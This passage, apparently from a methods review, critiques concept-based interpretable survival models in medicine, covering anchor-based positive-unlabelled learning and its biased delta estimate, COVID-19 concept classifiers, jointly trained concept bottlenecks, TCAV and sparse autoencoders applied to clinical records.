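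### From anchor to probability

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Ask clinicians which states matter for the outcome.
2. Pick one or more anchors for each state.
3. Hide the anchor, and train a classifier $g(x)$ to predict from the patient's other features $x$ whether the anchor is present. Zhou and colleagues use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.
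4. Estimate $\delta = p(\text{anchor}\mid\text{concept})$, the share of patients with the concept who have the anchor. To do this, average $g$ over anchored patients who took no part in the training.
5. For each patient without the anchor, use $g(x)/\delta$ as the probability of the concept.
6. For each patient with the anchor, set the probability to 1.

The division in step 5 comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. If the anchor never occurs without the concept, then the chance of seeing the anchor equals the chance of seeing both together, which is

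$$p(\text{anchor}\mid x) = p(\text{concept}\mid x)\; p(\text{anchor}\mid \text{concept}, x)$$

If, in addition, the other features make no difference to which of the patients with the concept get the anchor, the last factor is simply $\delta$. The left-hand side is what $g$ estimates, so

$$g(x) = p(\text{concept}\mid x)\,\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(\text{concept}\mid x) = \frac{g(x)}{\delta}$$

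Suppose 30% of people with diabetes have a diabetes code, and the classifier estimates a 9% chance that a patient has the code. Then the patient's chance of having diabetes is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Four assumptions go into that number:

- **No false anchors.** The anchors for diabetes in the COVID-19 study include a mention of the word in a note, and a note can mention diabetes because the patient's mother has it.
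- **Conditional independence.** Every patient with the concept must have the same chance of getting the anchor, whatever their other features. Elkan and Noto call this "selected completely at random". Halpern and colleagues tried to protect it in free text by deleting the three words on either side of each anchor, since neighbouring words tend to give each other away.
- **An accurate $g$.** When $g$ is 0.09, about 9% of such patients should have the anchor. According to Elkan and Noto, logistic regression usually manages this reasonably well even when its form is not quite right for the data, while decision trees and several other methods need a correction.
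- **The right $\delta$.** Any error in $\delta$ passes straight into the probability of every patient without an anchor.

None of this matters if the classifier only has to rank patients, because dividing everyone's value by the same number leaves the order unchanged, as Halpern and colleagues note about their own scores. But Zhou and colleagues feed the probabilities themselves into a Cox model, so the scale matters.

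### Why the average gives too small a δ

Step 4 has a flaw. Since $g(x) = p(\text{concept}\mid x)\,\delta$, averaging $g$ over the anchored patients gives $\delta$ times their average $p(\text{concept}\mid x)$. The result is $\delta$ only if that average is 1.

Elkan and Noto set it to 1 in their proof because anchored patients certainly have the concept, and Zhou and colleagues repeat the step. But that certainty comes from the anchor, which $x$ leaves out. A woman with a diabetes code, a normal glucose reading and no insulin order certainly has diabetes, but her features other than the code might suggest a chance of only 20%. Bekker and Davis state that the proof needs the classes to be separable, meaning that the other features must be enough to tell everyone with the concept from everyone without it. In that case, there would be little uncertainty left for a probability to express.

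In the diabetes example, where the true $\delta$ is 0.30, suppose the other features give anchored patients an average probability of 0.50. The average of $g$ over these patients is then 0.15, and the procedure uses that as its estimate of $\delta$. The patient with $g = 0.09$ gets 0.09/0.15, or 60%, instead of 30%. Every patient without a code gets double the right value, so any of them whose true chance is above 25% crosses the 50% line and counts as a newly found diabetic. For a patient with $g = 0.24$, whose true chance is 80%, the formula gives 160%.

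Anchored patients' values stay at 1, so a Cox model can't correct for the doubling by halving its coefficient. The model therefore treats a 30% chance of diabetes as 60% of a confirmed case.

An auditor can look for this error without knowing the true $\delta$. No probability exceeds 1, so an accurate $g$ never exceeds $\delta$, even at its highest value. An average is below the maximum unless all the values are equal. If $g$ is accurate, any spread in its values among the anchored patients therefore means that the averaged estimate is too small.

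The published recall figures suggest that this happened in the COVID-19 study. Recall here is the share of anchored patients to whom the classifier would have given a probability above 0.5 using only their other features. Dividing by the average of $g$ forces the anchored patients' values to average 1, and this should hold roughly in the test set as well. Yet the classifier for being immunocompromised flagged only 38% of its anchored patients. If the other 62% had values of at most 0.5, the flagged patients' values must have averaged at least 1.8 to bring the overall mean up to 1. If $g$ is well calibrated, the true $\delta$ would therefore be at least 1.8 times the estimate. The same arithmetic gives a factor of at least 1.4 for diabetes, 1.3 for obesity and 1.01 for inpatient status, so the inpatient estimate could be nearly right. These figures are rough, particularly for the immunocompromised,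 with only 168 anchored patients in the test set. They could also reflect a poorly calibrated $g$, which would be a different fault in the same probabilities.

Elkan and Noto also considered using the maximum of $g$ as the estimate, which needs only the weaker assumption that the other features determine whether the concept is present for at least some patients. They preferred the average because the maximum depends on a single patient and so varies a lot from sample to sample. In their demonstration, on artificial data with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, the average gave 0.193 against a true value of 0.2. We would expect this accuracy if the features left little doubt about the labelled points, but obesity and a weakened immune system are harder to infer from a patient's other data.

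Step 5 adds a smaller error in the same direction. The formula $g/\delta$ gives the chance of the concept before anyone looks for the anchor, but the procedure applies it only to patients who turned out not to have one. Imagine 1,000 patients with $g = 0.09$ and a correct $\delta$ of 0.30. Of these, 300 have diabetes and 90 have the code. That leaves 910 without a code, 210 of whom have diabetes, or 23%. The procedure gives all 910 a probability of 30%, and so finds 363 diabetics where there are 300. Elkan and Noto's paper contains the right formula for this group,

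$$p(\text{concept}\mid x, \text{no anchor}) = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}$$

but neither Halpern and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues use it.

In the COVID-19 test set, 8.9% of patients had an anchor for diabetes. That could mean that 10% had diabetes and nearly all of them had an anchor, or that 30% had diabetes and fewer than a third of them had an anchor. No estimator can distinguish these cases using the records alone. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that doing so requires a further assumption, and that the assumptions researchers have proposed all attribute as many of the missing labels as possible to poor recording. These assumptions therefore lead to higher estimates of how common the disease is.

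### When coding depends on the patient

Conditional independence is probably the least realistic of the four assumptions. People with a disease get a code for it only if they see a doctor, and Bekker and Davis note that whether they do depends on how bad their symptoms are and on their social and economic position. Mild cases look more like healthy people, and doctors miss them most often.

Suppose a clinic's area has equal numbers of frequent and rare visitors, and half of each group has diabetes. Among the diabetics, 80% of frequent visitors and 20% of rare visitors have a code. The classifier gives frequent visitors a 40% chance of having a code and rare visitors a 10% chance. The overall $\delta$ is 0.5. Even with the correct $\delta$, the procedure gives frequent visitors an 80% chance of diabetes and rare visitors a 20% chance, when the true figure is 50% for both. The ranking is therefore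 wrong too. A survival model that uses this "diabetes" concept is partly using a measure of how often people go to the doctor.

Something like this seems to have affected the COVID-19 concepts. Zhou and colleagues found that fever and cough were recorded most reliably for outpatients, so a feverish patient's chance of having an anchor depended on whether the patient was an outpatient. They say that the independence assumption may fail in practice and is difficult to verify.

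A hospital that knows each patient's chance of being coded can weight the data to correct for missing codes. Bekker and Davis describe a scheme in which a coded patient from a group with a 20% coding rate enters the training data as five positive examples and minus four negative ones. Hospitals seldom know these rates. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* replaces them with a looser assumption about how labels arise, and *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) examines how to test whether labels are a random sample of the positives. The COVID-19 study used the basic method without such corrections.

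### What the COVID-19 classifiers found

The table shows test-set results for ten of the fourteen concepts that Zhou and colleagues report. "New positives" are patients without an anchor to whom the classifier assigned a probability above 0.5. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Concept | Patients with an anchor | New positives | Recall | Share of all patients flagged | Recall ÷ share flagged |
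|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | 3,914 | 227 | 0.974 | 43% | 2.3 |
| Old age | 3,158 | 147 | 0.956 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Fever | 1,021 | 4,171 | 0.826 | 53% | 1.5 |
| Cough | 1,862 | 4,023 | 0.815 | 59% | 1.4 |
| Shortness of breath | 1,005 | 1,518 | 0.767 | 24% | 3.1 |
| Hyperglycemia | 171 | 496 | 0.737 | 7% | 11 |
| COPD | 220 | 575 | 0.623 | 8% | 8.2 |
| Obesity | 433 | 2,157 | 0.610 | 26% | 2.4 |
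| Diabetes | 834 | 594 | 0.553 | 11% | 4.9 |
| Immunocompromised | 168 | 909 | 0.381 | 10% | 3.7 |

Recall alone is a poor guide to these classifiers, because a classifier that flags everybody has a recall of 1. The fever classifier finds 83% of the patients with a recorded fever, but it flags more than half of all patients, and flagging the same number at random would find 53%. Underestimating $\delta$ makes recall even less reliable, because it raises every patient's probability and so increases both recall and the number of new positives.

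Dividing recall by the share of patients flagged corrects for this. If the anchored patients are typical of everyone with the concept, the result is how many times more likely a flagged patient is to have the concept than a patient picked at random. The immunocompromised classifier has a higher ratio than the fever classifier, even though its recall is less than half as high. But the ratio can't be very high for common concepts. About 42% of patients have an inpatient anchor, which limits the inpatient classifier's ratio to 2.4, and its actual ratio is 2.3.

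Recall is low for some concepts, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining features may contain too little information about them or that logistic regression may be too simple to capture it.

Precision can't be calculated from these data, though it is the figure an auditor would most like to see. It is the share of flagged patients who really have the concept. The obesity classifier flagged 264 patients with an anchor and 2,157 without one, so its precision could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 2,157 are obese, to 100%, if all of them are. The true figure is unknown because the anchor is the only sign of obesity the researchers trusted, and these 2,157 patients lack it.

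An assumption about how common obesity is would narrow the range. If the anchored patients are typical and 20% of the patients are obese, a recall of 0.61 implies a precision of about 47%. If 40% are obese, the precision is about 94%. It is therefore worth checking a concept against outside figures for its prevalence. Bekker and Davis offer a substitute for when there are no such figures, recall squared divided by the share flagged, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. This measure can show that one obesity classifier is better than another, but not whether either is good.

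Positive-unlabelled learning is meant for gaps in the record, but Zhou and colleagues' summary of the cohort gives an age group for all 31,336 patients. A missing anchor for old age should therefore mean that the patient is younger than the cut-off. Unless the anchor is something other than recorded age, the 147 new positives are younger patients whom the classifier labelled as old because they resemble older patients. The case for using the method on inpatient status is better, since the place of the test is unknown for 7.1% of patients.

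Researchers who have independent labels can measure more than recall. When Elkan and Noto tested their method on a protein database, an earlier manual search had already identified the 348 positives among 4,906 unlabelled records, so they could compute precision directly. Halpern and colleagues had emergency physicians answer questions such as "Do you think this patient has pneumonia?" at the end of each visit, and collected between 1,082 and 62,589 answers for each of eight concepts. Using everything recorded by the end of the visit, the anchor-based classifiers had AUCs from 0.90 for weakened immunity to 0.97 for pneumonia and septic shock. This is good evidence that classifiers trained with anchors can rank patients correctly. It doesn't show whether 60% of patients given a probability of 0.6 have the condition, because the AUC depends only on the ranking.

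### Other ways to get concepts, and what they cost

The most direct alternative is to have experts label patients by reading their charts. *RELEAP*, which describes a method for using fewer labels, says that classifiers trained on chart review are more accurate than rules of thumb or clustering, but that the review is slow, expensive and impossible to scale up. Expert labels include true negatives, so they allow precision to be measured properly and need no $\delta$. But they don't always produce a better classifier. Halpern and colleagues trained classifiers on either 5,000 labelled patients or 200,000 patients with anchors only, and the anchor-trained classifiers did better for every concept except living in a nursing home. A hospital with a limited budget for chart review might get more from labelling a few hundred patients to check its anchor-based concepts than from labelling thousands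 to replace them.

Concepts can also come from a score that clinicians already use. *Explaining Longitudinal Clinical Outcomes Using Domain-Knowledge Driven Intermediate Concepts* (Kumar, Kannampallil and colleagues, 2023) takes its concepts from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades the failure of each organ system from 0 to 4. Its network uses 87 hourly laboratory tests and vital signs from intensive-care patients to predict upcoming organ scores, then combines these scores into a risk of death within the next 24 hours. Of the 22,904 patients, 2,043 died in hospital. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors in predicting death, predicting organ scores and filling in missing measurements.

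A computer can calculate SOFA scores from the record by a fixed formula, so labelling takes almost no extra work, and a score of 0 is a real negative. Clinicians also know what the numbers mean. But the choice of concepts is narrow. SOFA covers organ failure in patients whom a hospital is already monitoring closely, and would be little use for obesity or for an outpatient with a cough. It also has the proxy problem, because the cardiovascular grade depends partly on which blood-pressure drugs the doctors have given. To test the explanations, Kumar and colleagues removed one concept at a time and compared the fall in the prediction with the importance that the network had assigned to that concept. This checks whether the explanation fits the model, so an organ score could pass even if it were a very inaccurate measure of the organ's condition.

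*Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) aims for concepts that a clinician can read in full. It uses records from 34,212 people who had taken a treadmill test in the Detroit area, 3,921 of whom died within ten years. Each concept is a list of conditions, and a patient has the concept if any of them holds. For example, "Obesity/diabetes" covers a body mass index above 30, a diabetes diagnosis, diabetes medication, insulin, and a high reading on a long-term blood-sugar test.

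The clinician starts each concept's list with one feature, and a program proposes more. It favours features that would help the concepts reproduce the predictions of the model under study, and features that tend to occur in the same patients as those already accepted. The clinician accepts or rejects seven proposals for each of five concepts. These 35 quick decisions are far less work than labelling patients.

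The lists recovered the intended concepts with 98% accuracy, against 85% for classifiers trained on labelled examples. No clinician took part in that test. Instead, one of the two authors wrote the correct lists beforehand, and the program accepted any proposal that appeared on them. The 98% therefore measures how well the method recovers a written definition. A patient with undiagnosed diabetes still counts as healthy if they have no other item on the list. The concepts explain the predictions of a separate random forest and are not inputs to the risk score.

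The lists do give an auditor a definition to dispute line by line. One of the two conditions for "fitness" is a peak systolic blood pressure above 200 during the test, so a patient who reaches that pressure counts as fit even after a short, weak effort. "Cardiometabolic" contains every item from "obesity/diabetes" and from "dyslipidemia" (abnormal blood fats), so any patient who has either of those also has "cardiometabolic". An auditor can spot both oddities within a minute of reading, but equivalent faults in a logistic regression with more than a hundred weights could take much longer to find.

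Researchers can also derive the concepts from the data, or have a language model write them as questions about a patient's notes. *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series* (Sergeev, Burger and colleagues, 2025) learns groups of features from intensive-care records. Its network learns a set of weights for each feature, and an algorithm repeatedly groups features with similar weights during training. The paper compares these groups with ones that experts had defined by organ system or type of measurement. It uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and is higher for better models. For predicting deaths in one Swiss dataset, the area was 0.605 without groups, 0.623 with organ groups and 0.631 with the best learned groups. The last two differ by less than the variation between training runs.

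Learning the groups took no clinical time, and they predicted about as well as the experts' groups, but they were harder to interpret. A doctor who reviewed them could explain most of them, often as a patient's baseline state or a particular kind of shock, but some of the larger groups were mixtures. When the task was to predict sudden deterioration, the model put every feature into a single group, which Sergeev and colleagues take as a sign that grouping didn't help there. On artificial data with known groups, the method found the correct groups from only some starting points.

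A learned group also differs from a concept in that it only specifies which measurements belong together. It has no name until someone supplies one, and there is no fact about whether a patient "has" it. An auditor can check whether a patient has diabetes, but there is no record to check for a group that a doctor later labelled "shock, probably".

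## Ways to connect concepts to a survival model

Researchers can connect concepts to a risk score in several ways, which don't all support the same conclusions in an audit. The table compares four of them.

| Design | Did the outcome shape the concepts? | Can the input bypass the concepts? | Does correcting a concept change the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts first, survival model second | No | No | Yes |
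| Concepts beside raw features | No | Yes | Yes, but direct effects of raw features remain |
| Joint training through a bottleneck | Yes | No | Yes |
| Concepts located in a finished model | Indirectly, through the model | Yes, the model never needed them | No |

### Learning the concepts first

In the COVID-19 study, the diabetes classifier learns only to predict the diabetes anchor, without information about which patients became severely ill. If it gives too much weight to a saline drip, the reason must lie in the records of diabetes, and an auditor can look for it there without considering the survival model. The auditor can also test the classifier separately, for example against a chart review of patients who never had COVID-19.

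However, the Cox model uses the outcome to weight each concept by how well its estimate predicts severe illness. If the diabetes estimate tends to be higher for patients on hospital wards, the diabetes coefficient will include some of the risk associated with being on a ward.

*Evaluating Foundation Models with Pathological Concept Learning for Kidney Cancer* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests how well a survival model can perform with weak concept estimates. The study used microscope slides from 775 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. Its 30 concepts, which include necrosis (dead tissue), tumour size and spread beyond the kidney, came from staging guidelines and from pathology reports processed with the language model GPT-3.5. One of four pretrained image models converts each patch of a slide into numbers, and another network combines the patches to estimate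 the concepts. A Cox model then predicts survival from those estimates.

Gao and colleagues compared this with a Cox model that used the recorded yes-or-no labels and with models that used deep features, which are unnamed numbers a network learns while predicting survival. The table gives the average C-index over five test sets.

| Input to the survival prediction | HIPT | UNI | CONCH | CHIEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
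| Estimated concepts, Cox model | 0.678 | 0.714 | 0.725 | 0.715 |
| Deep features, Cox model | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.694 | 0.673 |
| Deep features, neural network | 0.672 | 0.682 | 0.702 | 0.679 |

The recorded labels, which need no image model, gave a C-index of 0.707. With three of the four image models, the estimated concepts ranked patients better than the labels they were supposed to reproduce. The estimates were not very accurate, with an average AUC of only 0.642 over the 30 concepts for CONCH, the model that gave the best C-index.

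Gao and colleagues suggest that the estimates, which are graded scores, may retain information from the image that yes-or-no labels lack. Some of that information could be concept leakage, but some could be legitimate. For example, a graded score for "tumour confined to the kidney, 4 cm or less" might distinguish a 2 cm tumour from a 3.9 cm one, which is still information about size. The network might also reduce the effect of mistakes in the labels. Separating these explanations would require finer labels, such as each tumour's measured size. The gap between 0.725 and 0.707 is also smaller than the standard deviation across test sets, 0.023, so it could be due to chance.

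The concept "surgical margins free of neoplasm", which means that the surgeon removed the whole tumour, is suspicious for a different reason. The network estimated it poorly, and Gao and colleagues explain that assessing margins depends on specific slides that public collections may not include. If the slide doesn't show the margin, the network has to estimate it from something else in the image, such as how aggressive the tumour looks.

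The researchers checked the explanations by comparing the coefficients with medical knowledge. As doctors would expect, invasion of the kidney's urine-collecting system raised the predicted risk most, and a small, confined tumour lowered it most. A leaky estimate of tumour size would probably also pass this check.

They also split patients into low-risk and high-risk groups and compared survival by sex and by race within each group. They found no significant differences and concluded that the method was unbiased. That conclusion is too strong. The high-risk group contained only 40 Black patients, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

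### Concepts beside raw features

If the Cox model receives raw features as well as concepts, the score has two parts:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k \beta_k\,\hat c_k(x)+\sum_j \gamma_j x_j$$

Here $\hat c_k(x)$ is the estimate of concept $k$, $\beta_k$ is its survival coefficient, and $\gamma_j$ is the survival coefficient of raw feature $j$. A raw feature can affect the score both through a concept and directly. Suppose an insulin order raises a patient's diabetes estimate from 0.2 to 0.8, diabetes has a coefficient of 0.4, and insulin has a coefficient of 0.3. The order adds 0.24 to the score through diabetes and 0.30 directly, so an auditor who reviews only the concepts would miss more than half of its effect.

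Suppose a clinician knows that the insulin was ordered for a temporary rise in blood sugar caused by steroids, and sets diabetes to 0. This removes the order's whole effect in a model with only the diabetes concept, but its direct effect of 0.30 remains in the mixed model.

The concept coefficients also become harder to interpret. Apart from the anchor, all the information in a concept estimate is already in the raw features, so the estimate helps the Cox model only where it differs from a weighted sum of them. A coefficient of zero for diabetes could mean that diabetes adds little risk, or that the glucose and insulin features already represent it.

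A survival model can rely heavily on the direct path from the raw features. When Zhou and colleagues gave the Cox model all the raw features as well as the concepts, it still selected blood urea nitrogen and drugs such as dexamethasone, and adding the concepts did not raise its C-index.

There is still a reasonable case for this design. Twenty-one concepts can't describe everything relevant about a patient, and without a direct path, the missing information can reach the score only by distorting a concept. With one, an auditor can at least see a coefficient for blood urea nitrogen. A partial version adds only numerical features, such as laboratory values, so drug orders can affect the score only through the concepts.

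### Joint training

Kirpichenko and colleagues built two models that learn concepts and survival together. SurvCBM, the main one, has a true bottleneck. For each concept, an image network outputs one logit, or raw score, per possible value. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If "no" has a logit of 1 and "yes" has a logit of 3, "yes" gets a probability of $e^3/(e^1+e^3)$, or 88%.

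SurvCBM joins the logits for all the concepts into one list $p$, which it passes to one of two survival models. One is the Cox model, with $b^\top p$ as the score. The other is the Beran estimator, which predicts a patient's survival from similar patients in the training data:

$$S(t\mid x)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{a_i}{1-\sum_{j<i}a_j}\right)^{\delta_i}$$

The training patients are ordered by their times $t_i$, and $\delta_i$ is 1 for an event and 0 for censoring. The weights $a_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for patients whose logits are closer to the new patient's. Suppose three training patients have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and had the event on days 2, 5 and 9. The new patient's chance of getting past day 2 is 1 − 0.2, or 80%, and the chance of getting past day 5 is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5/0.8), or 30%. If the first patient was instead censored on day 2, the first factor becomes 1 and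 the chance of getting past day 5 is 37.5%. With equal weights, the Beran estimator is the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It doesn't assume proportional hazards, but it has no coefficients to read.

Training minimises a combined loss:

$$\mathcal L=-\alpha L_{\text{surv}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{concept}}$$

$L_{\text{concept}}$ is the average of $-\ln q$ over the concepts, where $q$ is the probability the network gives to each concept's true value. $L_{\text{surv}}$ is a smoothed C-index, which gives each comparable pair a value between 0 and 1 that rises as the predicted times move apart in the right direction. Like the ordinary C-index, it doesn't measure calibration.

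The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much concept accuracy the model can give up for better ranking. At $\alpha=0.9$, a gain of 0.01 in the smoothed C-index offsets an increase of 0.09 in the concept loss. At $\alpha=0.1$, it offsets an increase of only about 0.001. Kirpichenko and colleagues tried several settings and kept those with the best results. An auditor needs to know the value of $\alpha$, because the outcome can change a concept's meaning more when $\alpha$ is high.

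#### Explanations from coefficients and from similar cases

To explain the Cox model's score, SurvCBM first converts the logits into probabilities $\pi$. The contribution of concept $i$ is then $b_i^\top\pi_i$, the sum of its values' probabilities, each multiplied by its coefficient. The calculation is similar to the one for Zhou and colleagues' COVID-19 score, but SurvCBM's Cox model uses logits instead of probabilities, so the explanation doesn't exactly describe how the model computes its score.

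The difference can be large, because adding the same number to all the logits of a concept leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose "no" has a coefficient of 0.2 and "yes" has 0.5. One patient has logits of 1 and 4, and another has 5 and 8. Both have a 95% probability of "yes", and the explanation gives both a contribution of about 0.49. But the concept adds 2.2 to the first patient's score and 5.0 to the second's, which gives the second patient about 16 times the hazard. The concept loss depends only on the probabilities, so it can't penalize such shifts in the logits. Unless the concept's coefficients add up to zero, a jointly trained model could use the overall level of the logits to carry information about survival that no explanation would show. Passing probabilities to the Cox model would prevent this.

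With the Beran estimator, the explanation method finds the training examples whose predicted survival curves are closest to the new input's, and counts how many share each of its concept values. In one example, each input is a picture of four digits, and each digit is a concept. All nine of the nearest training examples shared the new input's first digit, eight shared the second, two the third and two the fourth. Kirpichenko and colleagues conclude that the first two digits matter most, which matches how they generated the event times.

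Counting matches works less well when one value is very common. With ten equally common digits, we would expect about one match in nine by chance. But very few hospital patients have had a transplant, so nearly all the neighbours of a patient without one would match on that concept even if the model ignored it. An auditor should compare each count with how common the value is among all patients.

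#### SurvRCM and the experiments

In the second model, SurvRCM, an image network produces an embedding, a list of unnamed numbers, which the survival model uses directly, without a bottleneck. Separate small networks estimate the concepts from the same embedding. The loss has the same form, so the concept labels influence the embedding, but the survival model doesn't use the concept estimates. If a clinician corrects one, the survival prediction stays the same. Kirpichenko and colleagues acknowledge that SurvRCM's concepts don't directly explain its predictions. A screen showing its concept estimates next to its risk score could look identical to one for SurvCBM.

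All the experiments used images and simulated event times instead of patient data. Each input combined four small images from a standard collection of either handwritten digits or everyday photographs. For the photographs, the concepts were the numbers of animals, vehicles and flying objects, and whether there was a cat. A formula generated the event times from the true concepts plus random noise, and a random draw determined which cases were censored.

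On the digits, SurvCBM had a higher C-index than a network without concepts, especially with the Cox model, while SurvRCM had a lower one. When the hazard depended on the digits through a sine function, a weighted sum no longer fitted the hazard, and all the Cox versions performed about equally. SurvCBM with the Beran estimator did better than they did. It also did best on the photographs, although accuracy was low for every model.

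These experiments show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The event times depended only on the concepts, so a model that learned the concepts had all the information useful for predicting survival. Hospital concepts leave out much of what affects survival, so joint training can improve predictions by putting extra information into the concepts. The censoring was also random, which it probably wasn't in the COVID-19 data.

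#### Evidence from patients

Borole, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can interpretability and accuracy coexist in cancer survival analysis?*, present ConSurv, a concept bottleneck model that predicts risk from breast cancer patients' gene expression and clinical data. The model is meant to capture interactions that a linear Cox model misses, and they report that it keeps state-of-the-art performance and gives a biologically meaningful explanation for each prediction. An explanation can make biological sense and still misdescribe the model, so an auditor would also want to check whether changing a concept alters the prediction as the explanation implies.

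A talk in the Digital Pathology Association's *PV25 Schedule of Events* describes A-CEM, a jointly trained model that used 4,568 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Its concepts include tumour stage, the organ where the cancer began and the patient's age. Its F1 score for survival, which combines precision and recall, was 74%, compared with 80% for a model without concepts. For age, the F1 score was 66%, even though predictions one category off counted as correct. Hospitals already record patients' ages, so taking this concept directly from the record would be more reliable.

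*Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction* (2021) applied joint training to intensive-care records, using concepts that draw on expert knowledge. Its model predicted death in intensive care rather than the time until an event, so the study didn't test whether joint training works with censored data.

### Concepts located in a finished model

A hospital may already have an accurate model that nobody built around concepts. Researchers can still look for concepts inside it without retraining it. In a neural network, they can use a concept activation vector:

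1. Collect examples of patients with the concept and patients without it.
2. Run the model on both groups and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups by their activations. The direction from "without" to "with" is the concept activation vector, $v$.
4. Measure how the prediction changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. This is the directional derivative, $\nabla h\cdot v$, where $\nabla h$ lists the prediction's sensitivity to each activation.

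Suppose a model's prediction has sensitivities of 0.5 and −0.2 to two activations, and the diabetes direction is (0.6, 0.8). The directional derivative is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14, so a small step in the diabetes direction raises the prediction.

In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) extended the method to networks that read a patient's record over time. They measured separately whether the model encodes a concept, whether the concept is present in a given example, and whether it influences the predictions. The separation is useful because a model can encode diabetes without using it in its predictions. They tested the method on an intensive-care benchmark and on artificial data, where they could isolate individual effects.

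The vector depends on which patients are used in step 1. If those with diabetes are older than those without, the vector will partly represent age, and moving along it could raise the prediction even if the model doesn't use diabetes. Matching the two groups on age would reduce this problem, but an auditor can't match on every characteristic.

#### Surv-TCAV

*Surv-TCAV* (Pastore, 2025), a protocol still marked as in development, adapts the method to a survival model made of decision trees. It uses data from 276 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, the liver disease in Tibshirani's Lasso example. The model is an accelerated failure time model, which predicts survival time directly instead of a hazard. Its C-index averaged 0.837 over 25 random splits of the data.

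Decision trees lack the internal activations of a neural network, so Pastore looks for directions among the numerical input features. A tree's predictions also change in jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The protocol instead averages the effect of small steps over 80 randomly perturbed copies of the input.

Thresholds in the training data define most of the concepts. For example, "low albumin" means a value in the lowest quarter. The table shows how much the predicted survival time changes along each direction, in standard deviations of the prediction.

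| Concept | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Cholestasis (blocked bile flow) | −0.247 (−0.591 to 0.085) |
| Older age | −0.184 (−0.315 to −0.053) |
| Low albumin | −0.172 (−0.304 to −0.031) |
| Clinical complications | −0.122 (−0.189 to −0.058) |
| Coagulopathy (poor clotting) | −0.060 (−0.135 to 0.024) |

The intervals for cholestasis and coagulopathy include zero. All the effects come from the last split, whose validation set has only about 55 patients, about seven of whom have cholestasis. According to the protocol, the predictions are on a logarithmic scale, but the unstandardised effect for cholestasis is −809, which is far too large for a logarithm of survival time and looks like a number of days.

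A more basic problem with the result for clinical complications is that a model could show the same effect without using any of the signs that define the concept. A patient counts as having complications if they have fluid in the abdomen, swelling or spider-like blood vessels on the skin. The protocol treats these signs as categories and looks for directions only among the numerical features, so the "complications" direction contains things like age and laboratory values that tend to accompany complications, but not the complications themselves.

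#### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also search for concepts without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies one to models that predict outcomes from 48 hours of intensive-care data. The main example predicts death in hospital and was trained on records of 28,626 stays, 14.1% of which ended in death. Its outcome is yes or no, so it isn't strictly a survival model.

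The dictionary has 1,280 entries. Each entry specifies a few clinical variables and up to four periods when the pattern is active. A language model names each entry based on its variables and on patients in whom the pattern is strongly active. For example, "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" combines rising urea and creatinine with falling urine output.

Of the 1,280 entries, 479 were active in more than 1% of stays, and 385 of these were significantly associated with death. Of the 385, 223 were associated with higher mortality and 162 with lower mortality. If none of the 479 had any association with death, about 24 would have passed the test by chance, so the overall pattern is real. But these associations are with patients' outcomes, so they don't show that the model uses these concepts.

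For example, suppose a model predicts death using only lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have high lactate and 40% of them die, while 5% of the other 800 die. Kidney injury is present in 120 of the patients with high lactate and 80 of the others, and does not change the risk within either group. Then 52 of the 200 patients with kidney injury die (26%), against 68 of the 800 without it (8.5%). Kidney injury is strongly associated with death, with an odds ratio of about 3.8, but the model would give the same predictions if someone erased it from the records.

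To find out whether a model uses an entry, researchers have to change the entry and see how the prediction changes. Yeo and colleagues did this with 500 patients. Switching off the 26 entries their method ranked most important changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 entries taken in random order. This is much better evidence of use than the associations with death, but it supports the ranking as a whole, not the importance of each of the 385 entries.

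Even an entry that the model uses may not match its name. "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" includes a type of insulin, perhaps because many of the patients had diabetes. "Sustained Hemodynamic Stability" gives weight to a heart-failure marker, although none of the example patients had been tested for it. "Sustained Normal Temperature" effectively detects a single variable. "Vasopressor-Dependent Hyperlactatemia" has the strongest link to death among the published examples. It includes a drug that doctors give to raise blood pressure, so it partly reflects a treatment decision.

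Four experienced clinicians rated 30 of the names, and each clinician's average score was between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. They saw the same kind of information that the language model had used, including the example patients. The ratings therefore show that the names fit the examples, but the entries might mean something else in patients where they are less active. Six of the names received a score of 2 or lower from at least one clinician. Some of these, such as "Cardiogenic Shock", named a specific cause that the variables couldn't establish.

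The entries also vary between training runs. When Yeo and colleagues retrained the system with different random starting points and matched similar entries, 77% of the pairs shared at least two of their three main variables. But the strengths of matched entries' responses to the same patients had a correlation of only about 0.41. Two auditors who trained separate dictionaries on the same model could therefore both find an entry called "kidney injury" but disagree about which patients it applies to.

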